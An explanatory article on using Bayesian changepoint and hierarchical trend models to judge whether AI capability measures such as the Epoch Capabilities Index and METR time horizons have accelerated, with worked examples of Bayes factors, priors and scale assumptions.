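# Bayesian changepoint and hierarchical trend models for AI capability data

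## The data, the question and the basic ideas

Bayesian changepoint models describe a trend that may change at an unknown date. Fitting one to a series of measurements gives a probability that the trend changed, along with a range of plausible dates and sizes for the change. Hierarchical trend models estimate several trends at once, so that the estimate for a series with few measurements also draws on data from the others. Both are suited to estimating the probability that the capabilities of AI models have begun to grow faster.

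Part of the interest in these models comes from the hypothesis that progress may speed up sharply if AI systems take over the work of AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on combining test scores, lists detecting such accelerations among the uses of its method. Detection is difficult because a new leading model appears only about every two months, each measurement has a wide margin of error, and the usable record covers just a few years.

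### Two measures of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score a model, usually by the share it gets right. No single benchmark can support a long trend. On a hard benchmark, early models score near zero and later models near 100 percent, and at both ends models of very different ability get almost the same score. Two data series work around this problem.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same results. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's, and Epoch AI set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, at 150. Bogaart,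 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 in November for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Each data point in this series estimates the general ability behind a model's scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts these estimates into expected benchmark scores. A model at 140 should score about 25 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and a model at 150 about 72 percent. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same ten-point gain raises the expected score only from 39 to 59 percent. In theory, ten points represent the same gain in ability between 100 and 110 as between 140 and 150. The slope in points per year has no meaning by itself, but a change in the slope has. If the best score on this scale rose by 8 points a year and later by 12, progress became 50 percent faster.

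The other series comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on the same set. The easiest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics processors to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

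According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. That length, the model's time horizon, is one point in the series. It measures human working time, and models usually finish much sooner. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

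These points are rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The error had historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and it grows as fewer tasks are hard enough for models to fail. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

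### Why the time horizon needs a log scale

In a table that Epoch AI compiled from METR's estimates, GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of 0.04 minutes (two to three seconds), and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 289 minutes, about 7,000 times longer. On a linear axis that reaches 289 minutes, GPT-4's 5.4 minutes would be at 2 percent of the height, and all earlier models would be close to zero. Any quantity that doubles at regular intervals seems, on a linear axis, to have started rising sharply only recently.

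Analysts therefore plot the logarithm of the time horizon. Each doubling then takes up the same height, so steady doubling makes a straight line and a bend in the line is a change in the doubling time. METR also has an empirical reason to use the logarithm, because an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Analysts can plot the ECI without taking its logarithm. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady slope on the ECI meant about the same as a steady doubling time.

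The log scale is a convention, and it can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. In the new estimates, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On METR's original estimates, the leading models' horizon rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024, which covers most of that flat range. If Fithian is right, steady gains in ability would have produced a faster climb on the log plot in those months than afterwards, so a bend in the plotted line doesn't necessarily mean that the pace of progress changed.

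### Frontier points

Epoch AI's data of September 2026 contain about 230 models released since the start of 2023, but most of them are of little use for this question. Developers release small, cheap models as well as their best ones. GPT-5 nano, for example, came out on the same day as GPT-5 and scored nine points lower. A line fitted to all the releases would reflect changes in the mix of large and small models as well as the progress of the best ones. Analysts therefore usually keep only the frontier points, which are the models that scored higher than every earlier model. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this rule to time horizons.

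Keeping only the models that set a record discards most of the data. Of those 230 or so models, 18 set an overall record, counting from GPT-4 onward. In an earlier analysis covering December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found 17 frontier points among 149 models. Its table of METR's time horizons has 33 models, of which 15 set a record. Only two of those 15, GPT-2 and a version of GPT-3, came out before 2023, so the early part of the time-horizon trend depends on them.

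The points are also unevenly spaced. After GPT-4 in March 2023, no model set a new ECI record until Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, and three more models did so by late June. A model can join the frontier by a margin much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 of a point, while the 90 percent interval for GPT-4 ran from about 121 to 130. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index to new data. GPT-5.2 was two points below Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier analysis and slightly above it in the September data.

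### What "accelerated" can mean

People who say that AI progress has accelerated may be answering any of three questions, and they often treat evidence for one answer as evidence for another.

One question is whether a break occurred. A break, or changepoint, is a date at which the parameters of the trend change. A slowdown is a break, and so is a one-off jump after which growth returns to its earlier pace.

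If there was a break, did the growth rate (the slope of the capability measure against release date) rise, and how much did it change? The data may show clearly that the later slope is steeper even when the date of the break is uncertain.

Past scores alone are not enough to tell whether the faster rate will last. A forecaster also has to judge how often breaks happen and what caused the last one, since the gains from a new training method, for example, may run out.

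Suppose an analyst gives 80 percent to a break in the trend, 90 percent to a rise in growth if there was a break, and 50 percent to the faster rate lasting another two years if growth did rise. The probability of all three is the product, 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36 percent. Anyone who planned for the next two years using the 80 percent figure would be using a probability more than twice as high as it should be.

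The shape of the change also matters. A kink is a change of slope with no gap in level. A jump is a one-off change of level. In smooth acceleration, the growth rate rises gradually, with no break at any date. The three can look alike, as an invented index shows.

| Shape of the change | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump: 10 points a year throughout, plus 5 at once just after year 1 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
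| Kink: 10 points a year in year 1, then 15 a year | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Smooth: a growth rate that climbs evenly from 7.5 to 22.5 points a year | 10 | 25 | 45 |

An analyst with measurements at one and two years could not tell the three paths apart, yet their forecasts for the third year differ by ten points. Models released between those two dates would provide only limited help, because the paths are never more than five points apart during the second year, and the 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in Epoch AI's September data, is more than six points wide.

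### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of data. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior is the probability an analyst assigns before taking the data into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability that a break occurred, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the observed scores have a probability of 0.12 under a trend with a break and 0.02 under a steady trend. The Bayes factor is 0.12 / 0.02 = 6. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the posterior probability of a break is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent.

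The figure of 0.12 is an average. The hypothesis that a break occurred doesn't give the data a definite probability until the analyst specifies how large the break might have been. An analyst might allow four possible growth rates after the break and consider them equally likely. If the data have a probability of 0.40 under one rate, 0.08 under another and practically zero under the other two, the average is 0.48 / 4 = 0.12. This average is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives the data, averaged over its prior for the unknown parameters. In real applications, the average also runs over the date of the break, the starting level and the amount of noise, and the sum becomes an integral.

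A trend with a break can always fit the data at least as well as a straight line because it has more parameters to adjust, so comparing best fits would never favor the straight line. The marginal likelihood instead averages over each model's possible parameter values, so those that fit badly lower the more flexible model's score.

The same feature makes the result depend on which growth rates the analyst allows. Suppose a more cautious colleague allows eight growth rates, and the extra four are so extreme that the data are practically impossible under any of them. With the same scores, the average falls to 0.06, the Bayes factor to 3 and the posterior probability to 43 percent.

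A posterior can also cover a quantity such as a growth rate. A 90 percent credible interval is a range that contains the quantity with 90 percent posterior probability, given the model and its priors. In the current ECI, for example, Epoch AI reports each model's score as the mean of a posterior distribution, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale.) Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gave better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparison between models as the benefits of switching to a Bayesian model. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is instead a confidence interval. METR drew repeated random samples from its data and recorded how much the estimate varied, a procedure that requires no prior.

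### What the Bayesian treatment buys, and its price

A Bayesian analysis is useful for studying acceleration because it directly gives the probability that a break occurred, which is what people want to know. A conventional significance test gives the probability of data at least this extreme if no break occurred, and readers regularly mistake that for the probability that no break occurred. A Bayesian analysis can also average over all the possible dates of a break, whereas a simpler analysis picks the best-fitting date and treats it as known. The analyst must write down the assumptions, so a critic can change them and rerun the calculation.

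With so few data points, the conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. Several hundred precise measurements would outweigh most reasonable priors, but eighteen frontier points may not, especially if the supposed break leaves only a few of them on one side. Only five of the eighteen came out before September 2024. With a Bayes factor of 6, analysts who start with a 5, 20 or 50 percent probability of a break end at 24, 60 or 86 percent respectively. That prior probability comes largely from an assumed break rate, the chance of a break per year or per new data point. The Bayes factor depends on an effect-size prior, the assumed distribution of how much the growth rate changes when a break occurs. Both the prior probability and the Bayes factor therefore include a judgement that a few years of model releases can do little to check.

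## Putting many benchmark scores on one scale

Epoch AI estimates the ECI from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are empty because evaluators seldom run old models on new benchmarks, or new models on benchmarks that earlier models had already mastered. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Barry announced a new method for estimating the index. The method combines Bayesian estimation with item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

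### From capability to expected score

The method gives each AI model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. The formula multiplies this gap by the slope, which gives 0.97 for ARC-AGI and 0.37 for WeirdML, and converts the results to expected scores of 72 and 59 percent. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI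 and about 35 on WeirdML.

The same curve can be used in reverse to estimate a model's capability from its scores. Near the middle of the score range, a gain of ten percentage points corresponds to about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. A benchmark with a steep curve, such as ARC-AGI, therefore gives precise estimates, but only within a narrow band of capability, because outside that band nearly every score is close to 0 or 100 percent. Even on ARC-AGI, scores from 95 to 99 percent span 8 ECI points, so a small error in a high score can change the estimate substantially.

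Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to a common scale. Suppose an older and a newer benchmark both have a slope of 1. An early model scored 50 percent on the older benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A later model scored 95 percent on the older benchmark and 20 percent on the newer one, so its capability is 2.9 units above the older benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 units below the newer one's. The newer benchmark is therefore 4.3 units harder. A third model that scored 50 percent on the newer benchmark is then 4.3 units more capable than the early model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. If the later model had scored 99 percent on the older benchmark instead of 95, the gap would be 6.0 units. The real fit uses all the scores at once, so no single link matters this much, but long distances on the scale still depend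 on chains of such comparisons.

The calculation does not use release dates, training compute or the developer's name. The fit pools benchmarks to measure capability and assumes nothing about how capability changes over time, so if the frontier points fall close to a straight line or bend away from one, smoothing did not produce that pattern. Pooling growth rates is a separate step, done after the index is built.

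### Noise and priors

Actual scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is the expected score, μ, and its spread is

standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is a noise level that differs by benchmark. With σ at 0.1, scores scatter by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50 percent, by 6 points around 90 percent and by 2 points around 99 percent. The two parameters of the beta distribution are μk and (1 − μ)k, where k = (1 − 4σ²) / 4σ². At σ = 0.1, k is 24.

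For models close to a benchmark's difficulty, the benchmark's weight in the index is roughly proportional to the square of the ratio of its slope to its noise level, so halving the noise would quadruple the weight. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would count about seven times as much as a WeirdML score for a model near 145.

Epoch AI sets the priors on a raw scale, before converting anything to ECI points.

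| Quantity | Prior on the raw scale |
|---|---|
| Capability of each model | Uniform between −50 and 50 |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Uniform between −50 and 50, with all difficulties summing to zero |
| Slope of each benchmark | Lognormal around 1, with a spread learned from the data and all slopes multiplying to 1 |
| Noise level of each benchmark | Lognormal, with a typical value and a spread learned from the data, and always below 0.5 |

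The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range of 100 raw units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability is only 5 units above the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score above 99 percent. The priors therefore exclude almost nothing, and a model's position depends almost entirely on its scores.

The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical, so the fit also estimates how much benchmarks differ from one another. If the well-measured benchmarks have similar slopes, the prior narrows, and a benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to the typical one. The prior stays loose if the slopes differ widely. The spreads and the typical noise level need priors of their own, called hyperpriors. Epoch AI centres the hyperprior for the spread of the log slopes on 0.5, a value at which about two-thirds of benchmarks would have slopes between 0.6 and 1.65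 times the typical one. It centres the hyperprior for the typical noise level on 0.1. Both hyperpriors are loose enough for the scores to move the estimates away from these values.

### Fixing the scale

The expected score depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would therefore leave all the predictions unchanged. So would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Requiring the difficulties to sum to zero removes the first ambiguity, and requiring the slopes to multiply to 1 removes the second.

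A computer program, the sampler, then draws several thousand sets of values for all the unknowns, with more probable sets appearing more often. Each set, or draw, contains a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Epoch AI runs the sampler as four separate chains and accepts the result only if they agree closely. The sampling is slow without special preparation, because capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated. High scores can mean that the models are strong or that the benchmark is easy, and the draws have to cover both possibilities unless other scores distinguish them.

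The last step converts each draw to ECI points with the two anchor models:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (capability − capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (capability of GPT-5 − capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The anchors are fixed at 130 and 150 in every draw, so uncertainty about the distance between them becomes uncertainty in the other models' scores. Suppose a newer model is 2.0 raw units above GPT-5. In a draw where the anchors are 2.0 units apart, it gets an ECI of 170. In a draw where they are 2.2 units apart, it gets 168.2, and every other model above GPT-5 moves closer to 150 in the same proportion. The errors of recent frontier points are therefore correlated, which matters when fitting a trend to them.

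### What changed from the earlier method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the same logistic curve but fitted it by least squares. It chose the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of the squared errors and a penalty on large parameter values. To fix the scale, it set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1.

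The paper's weakness was how it measured uncertainty. It set each error bar by moving one model's capability away from its best value until the fitting error rose by 5 percent. That threshold doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so a reader could not tell how likely the true value was to lie inside the bar. Readers could also learn little from overlapping bars about which of two models was better. With the Bayesian fit, the share of draws in which one model beats the other is the posterior probability that it is more capable. This is useful for frontier points, since a model often takes the lead by a fraction of a point.

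The treatment of noise also changed, from ordinary least squares to a beta distribution. Least squares penalizes a miss of three percentage points equally whether the expected score is 50 percent or 98 percent. The beta distribution penalizes the miss near 98 percent much more, which is reasonable because scores there vary less. It also makes the index more sensitive to scores near the very top of a benchmark.

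### Perfect scores

A beta distribution has no usable density at exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces scores of 0 with 0.001 and scores of 1 (100%) with 0.999 before fitting. Tim H (2026) criticised this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

The estimate is sensitive to the value that replaces a perfect score because the formula for the beta distribution contains the logarithm of the distance between a score and 100 percent. On that logarithmic scale, the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is as large as the step from 0.9 to 0.99. If the only evidence about a model is a perfect score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope and a noise level of 0.1, the best-fitting ECI is about 163 when the analyst replaces the score with 0.99, 167 with 0.999 and 169 with 0.9999. The choice also changes the strength of the evidence. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies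 the Bayes factor for an expected score of 97 percent over one of 90 percent by almost 50, even though the model's answers are the same.

A model's other scores also constrain its position on the scale, so the effect in the full index must be smaller than in this example. It won't be even across the series, however. Perfect scores come mostly from strong recent models on older benchmarks, so the cut-off can stretch the latest part of the scale relative to the rest. Analysts look for a recent acceleration in that same part.

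One remedy is to model the number of questions answered correctly. A perfect score then needs no adjustment, and 30 correct answers out of 30 count as weaker evidence than 1,000 out of 1,000. But some benchmarks in the index report average progress through a game or a mean grade for a piece of writing, which can't be modeled this way. A simpler precaution is to refit the index with several cut-offs and see whether the growth rates change.

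Faulty questions distort the top of the scale in the opposite direction. If 5 percent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, even a flawless model will score about 95 percent. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the logistic curve converts that score to a capability 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however much more capable the model really is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists such errors among its limitations. It also warns that the estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet and scores on the flat bottom of the curve give the fit little information.

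### One axis or four

Giving each model a single capability number assumes that models differ only in general ability, which is roughly true. The same paper compared actual scores with those its fit predicted and found an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The prediction errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

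When models are strong in different fields, the choice of benchmarks can decide which one counts as the frontier. Epoch AI also computes versions of the index from the benchmarks of one field, and its author page *Alexander Barry* gives the results for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A general index with more coding benchmarks and fewer mathematical ones could have reversed the order. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also nearly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

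The obvious response is to estimate several abilities for each model. In September 2026 researchers extended the index to four axes, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model carries out alone) and legacy question answering. They also put human groups on the scale, from the average person to committees of experts. In this version, each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The four-axis index predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis index did.

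The difficulty was a lack of data. Only 6 percent of the table was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the sampler produced two different sets of axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The runs still didn't produce the same axes until the researchers added a second prior, under which each new release in a model family was likely to improve on the one before, and by more if more time had passed.

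Even then, four of the ten runs settled on a second solution. It fitted the scores equally well but placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently, mainly on the agentic axis, and its predicted dates for models overtaking people differed by months or years. The six-to-four split does not mean the majority solution has a 60 percent probability, because a sampler can get stuck in the region around one solution, and the number of runs in each region then depends partly on where they started.

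The second prior also makes acceleration harder to measure. It links expected improvement to elapsed time, so the ability estimates already contain an assumption about growth. Where a model has few scores, the prior will pull its position towards steady progress within its family, and a trend fitted to those positions will partly recover that assumption. The effect is substantial on the legacy axis. Nobody had tested a frontier model on the benchmarks that mainly define that axis, so the positions of recent models there came from the prior. The one-axis index describes each model less fully but avoids this circularity.

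### An index with no natural unit

Every minute is the same length, but nothing outside the fit guarantees that a rise from 120 to 130 on the ECI is as large an advance as a rise from 150 to 160. The two are equal only under the assumption that every benchmark follows the same logistic shape. Stretching or compressing part of the scale can add a bend to a steady trend or remove a real one, without changing any model's rank. This problem remains however many axes the scale has.

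Benchmark scores may provide little evidence about which scale is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year for two years and then 12 a year. Counting each point above 136 as two-thirds of a point turns this into steady growth of 8 a year. The last two columns of the table give scores on a benchmark with WeirdML's difficulty and slope. The first of these columns assumes the original scale is right, and the second gives the predictions of an ordinary logistic curve fitted to the rescaled index.

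| Year | Original index | Rescaled index | Score, original scale | Score, curve on rescaled index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 136 | 136 | 32% | 36% |
| 3 | 148 | 144 | 55% | 56% |
| 4 | 160 | 152 | 76% | 74% |

Growth rose by half in one account and didn't change in the other, yet the two never differ by more than about four percentage points, which is well within the noise of a typical benchmark.

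A steeper benchmark would be even less useful here. ARC-AGI scores rise from 20 to 80 percent between about 139 and 152, entirely above 136. Compressing that part of the scale by a third would make the benchmark's estimated slope 1.5 times as steep without changing the predictions for models in that range. Only benchmarks whose useful range spans the supposed bend can show whether the scale changes there, and these tend to be the shallow ones, which measure each model least precisely.

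The choice of benchmarks can produce the same effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If new benchmarks increasingly test the skills that developers are training for, the scale gives more weight to those skills, and progress on it can speed up without any change in the abilities that the older benchmarks measured.

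This objection has some good replies, but none fully answers it. The arbitrary choice of anchor values is harmless, because other values would multiply every growth rate by the same factor. The only problem is if some parts of the scale are stretched more than others. The logistic assumption limits this, because one set of capabilities has to fit dozens of benchmarks at once. A four-point discrepancy that is too small to detect on one benchmark could be detectable across ten that span the same range, if their errors are independent.

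Under the ECI's statistical model, each point an AI model gains multiplies the odds corresponding to its expected score on a benchmark by a constant factor. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML, regardless of the AI model's starting ECI. A claim that the ECI accelerated is therefore a claim that the odds of success on benchmarks began to multiply faster, which is narrower than the claim that AI began to grow more intelligent at a faster rate.

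Agreement with METR's time horizon, which does have a natural unit, is limited evidence for the shape of a capability trend, because two measures can correlate strongly over a long rise and still disagree greatly about a bend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models that had both, and got an R² of 0.85 on the rest, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. But the original and rescaled indices in the table above have an R² of 0.99 with each other, and only one of them accelerates. Whether the time horizon's own growth is steady also depends on the choice of scale, as Fithian's re-estimate showed.

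A more direct test is to refit the index with other S-shaped curves, and with only the benchmarks that existed before the suspected break. If the acceleration disappears under a curve that predicts the scores about as well, the evidence for it came mostly from the choice of curve. If the acceleration remains, the result is less conclusive, because a distortion shared by all the benchmarks would also remain.

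## Estimating a change of growth rate in one series

Once the frontier points have scores on a common scale, they form a single series of dates and scores. The simplest way to look for acceleration is to compare how well the series is fit by one straight line and by two lines of different slope that meet at a break.

### The one-break model

The model is

y = a + b·t + δ·max(0, t − c) + error

Here y is an AI model's score and t is its release date, in years from the start of the series. The starting level is a, and the growth rate before the break is b. Because max(0, t − c) is zero until the break date c and then rises by one each year, the third term adds nothing before the break and δ points a year after it, which makes the later growth rate b + δ. With a = 100, b = 10, c = 2 and δ = 7, the trend reaches 120 after two years, 137 after three and 154 after four. If y is the base-2 logarithm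 of the time horizon, the slopes are in doublings per year.

The error is the gap between a score and the trend. It includes measurement mistakes and real differences between releases, since some AI models are unusually good or bad for their release date. The standard version treats the errors as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ².

This model allows only kinks. To allow a jump as well, the analyst adds a term:

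y = a + b·t + λ·step(t − c) + δ·max(0, t − c) + error

The step function is 0 before the break and 1 after it, so λ is the size of the jump. Setting δ to zero leaves a pure jump.

Leaving out the jump term λ can produce a false acceleration. Suppose an index grows steadily for four years except for a single jump of 5 points after 2.4 years, and there are many evenly spaced measurements. The best-fitting kink then falls at 1.6 years, well before the jump, and raises the slope by 2.8 points a year. Including λ prevents this error but makes the new slope harder to estimate when data are scarce. With both λ and the slope change δ free, the line after the break depends only on the points after the break, which may number four or five. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried both approaches. Its candidate fits included a continuous line with at most one kink and a pair of unconnected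 lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

The statistical method is much older than the AI data. Smith (1975), in *A Bayesian approach to inference about a change-point*, based his inferences on the posterior probability of each possible changepoint in a sequence. Smith and Cook (1980), in *Straight Lines with a Change‐Point*, applied the idea to straight lines to infer when patients began rejecting transplanted kidneys. Carlin, Gelfand and Smith (1992), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems*, extended it to a broad family of models, including regressions that change. They used Gibbs sampling, which avoids difficult high-dimensional integrals by repeatedly drawing new values for some unknowns while holding the others fixed.

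### Priors for the unknowns

The starting level a and the early slope b appear in both the no-break and the one-break model, so their priors usually have little effect on the comparison. An analyst can even give them a flat prior over an infinite range, which is not a proper probability distribution because it does not integrate to one. But the prior for the change δ must be proper, as *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026), a paper on detecting a single change as data arrive, points out. If the analyst spreads this prior over an ever wider range, the average fit of the one-break model falls towards zero whatever the data are.

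A normal prior for δ with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 is reasonable for an invented index. It gives a probability of about 68 percent to a change of at most 5 points a year in either direction, and treats speeding up and slowing down as equally likely. For kinks, Yang and colleagues also centre the change on zero and make it independent of the earlier trend. For breaks that may include a jump, they suggest treating the new line as a fresh draw from the same distribution as the old one. If each slope has a prior standard deviation of 5, their difference has a standard deviation of 7.1. That prior seems too wide for AI progress, because much of what drives growth, such as spending on chips, is likely to continue through a break.

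The usual prior for the date c gives every date in some window the same probability. If the prior is uniform over months, the long gap after GPT-4 gets substantial weight, but if it is uniform over releases, that gap gets the same weight as any other interval. Analysts also tend to exclude dates near the ends of the series, because the slope after a very late break would depend on one or two models. In its earlier analysis of the index, Epoch AI considered only dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

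Analysts commonly give the error variance σ² an inverse-gamma prior, which covers only positive values and combines with normal errors to give exact formulas. *Detection of trend changes in time series using Bayesian inference* (Schütz and Holschneider, 2011) instead uses a prior proportional to 1/σ, which makes σ as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4.

### The Bayes factor at a known date

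Suppose an analyst fixed the break date before looking at the scores. The regression estimates that the slope rose by 7 index points a year at that date, with a standard error of 3. For now, the analyst treats the standard error as exact. The Bayes factor depends on how probable an estimate of 7 is under each model.

If there was no break, the true change is zero and the estimate is pure noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Its density at 7 is 0.0087. If there was a break, the estimate varies with both the noise and the true change, which has a prior standard deviation of 5. The variances add up to 9 + 25 = 34, so the estimate is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.8. Its density at 7 is then 0.0333, which is 3.8 times as high.

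Write s for the standard error, τ for the prior's standard deviation and z for the estimate divided by its standard error, here 7/3. Dividing one normal density by the other gives

Bayes factor = √(s² / (s² + τ²)) · exp[z²τ² / (2(s² + τ²))]

The square root is 0.51 and the exponential is 7.4, so their product is 3.8. The square root is always below 1 and penalizes the one-break model for spreading its prior over many sizes of change. A model that predicted a rise of exactly 7 would have had a Bayes factor of 15, but nobody could have chosen that prediction without seeing the data.

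*A general approximation to nested Bayes factors with informed priors* (Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2022) gives a version of this formula that also works when the prior is not centred on zero. It needs only an estimate and its standard error, so a reader can apply it to a published trend without the data. The result in the example is fairly weak evidence. On Harold Jeffreys's scale, as given in *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026), a Bayes factor above 3 is positive evidence and one above 10 is strong evidence.

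The Savage–Dickey density ratio is a shortcut to the same number. It applies when the simpler model is the larger one with a parameter fixed, as the no-break model is the one-break model with δ = 0. The analyst fits only the larger model and compares two densities:

Bayes factor for a break = prior density of δ at zero / posterior density of δ at zero

In the example, the posterior for δ is a normal distribution whose mean lies between the prior mean of 0 and the estimate of 7. The weight on the estimate is τ²/(s² + τ²), or 0.74, so the posterior mean is 5.1. The posterior standard deviation is 2.6. The density at zero falls from 0.080 in the prior to 0.021 in the posterior, again a ratio of 3.8, so the data made a change of zero about a quarter as plausible as before.

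Bartoš and Wagenmakers explain that the shortcut works only if the priors for the remaining parameters are the same in the no-break model as in the one-break model when δ is zero. Using the same independent priors in both models satisfies this condition. If the larger model also allows a jump, the analyst needs the joint density at δ = λ = 0.

### Probability of a break and probability of an increase

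With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 3.8 gives a posterior probability of a break of 3.8/4.8, or 0.79. The posterior mean of δ is two standard deviations above zero, so the probability that growth rose, given a break, is 0.98. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.77 that a break occurred and growth rose.

Reporting only the 0.98 is misleading because readers will take it for the probability that progress sped up. It is calculated on the assumption that a break occurred, with only the size and direction uncertain, so it doesn't reflect how likely a break was before seeing the data. Someone who started with a 5 percent probability of a break would end with a 17 percent probability of one, but would still compute the same 0.98.

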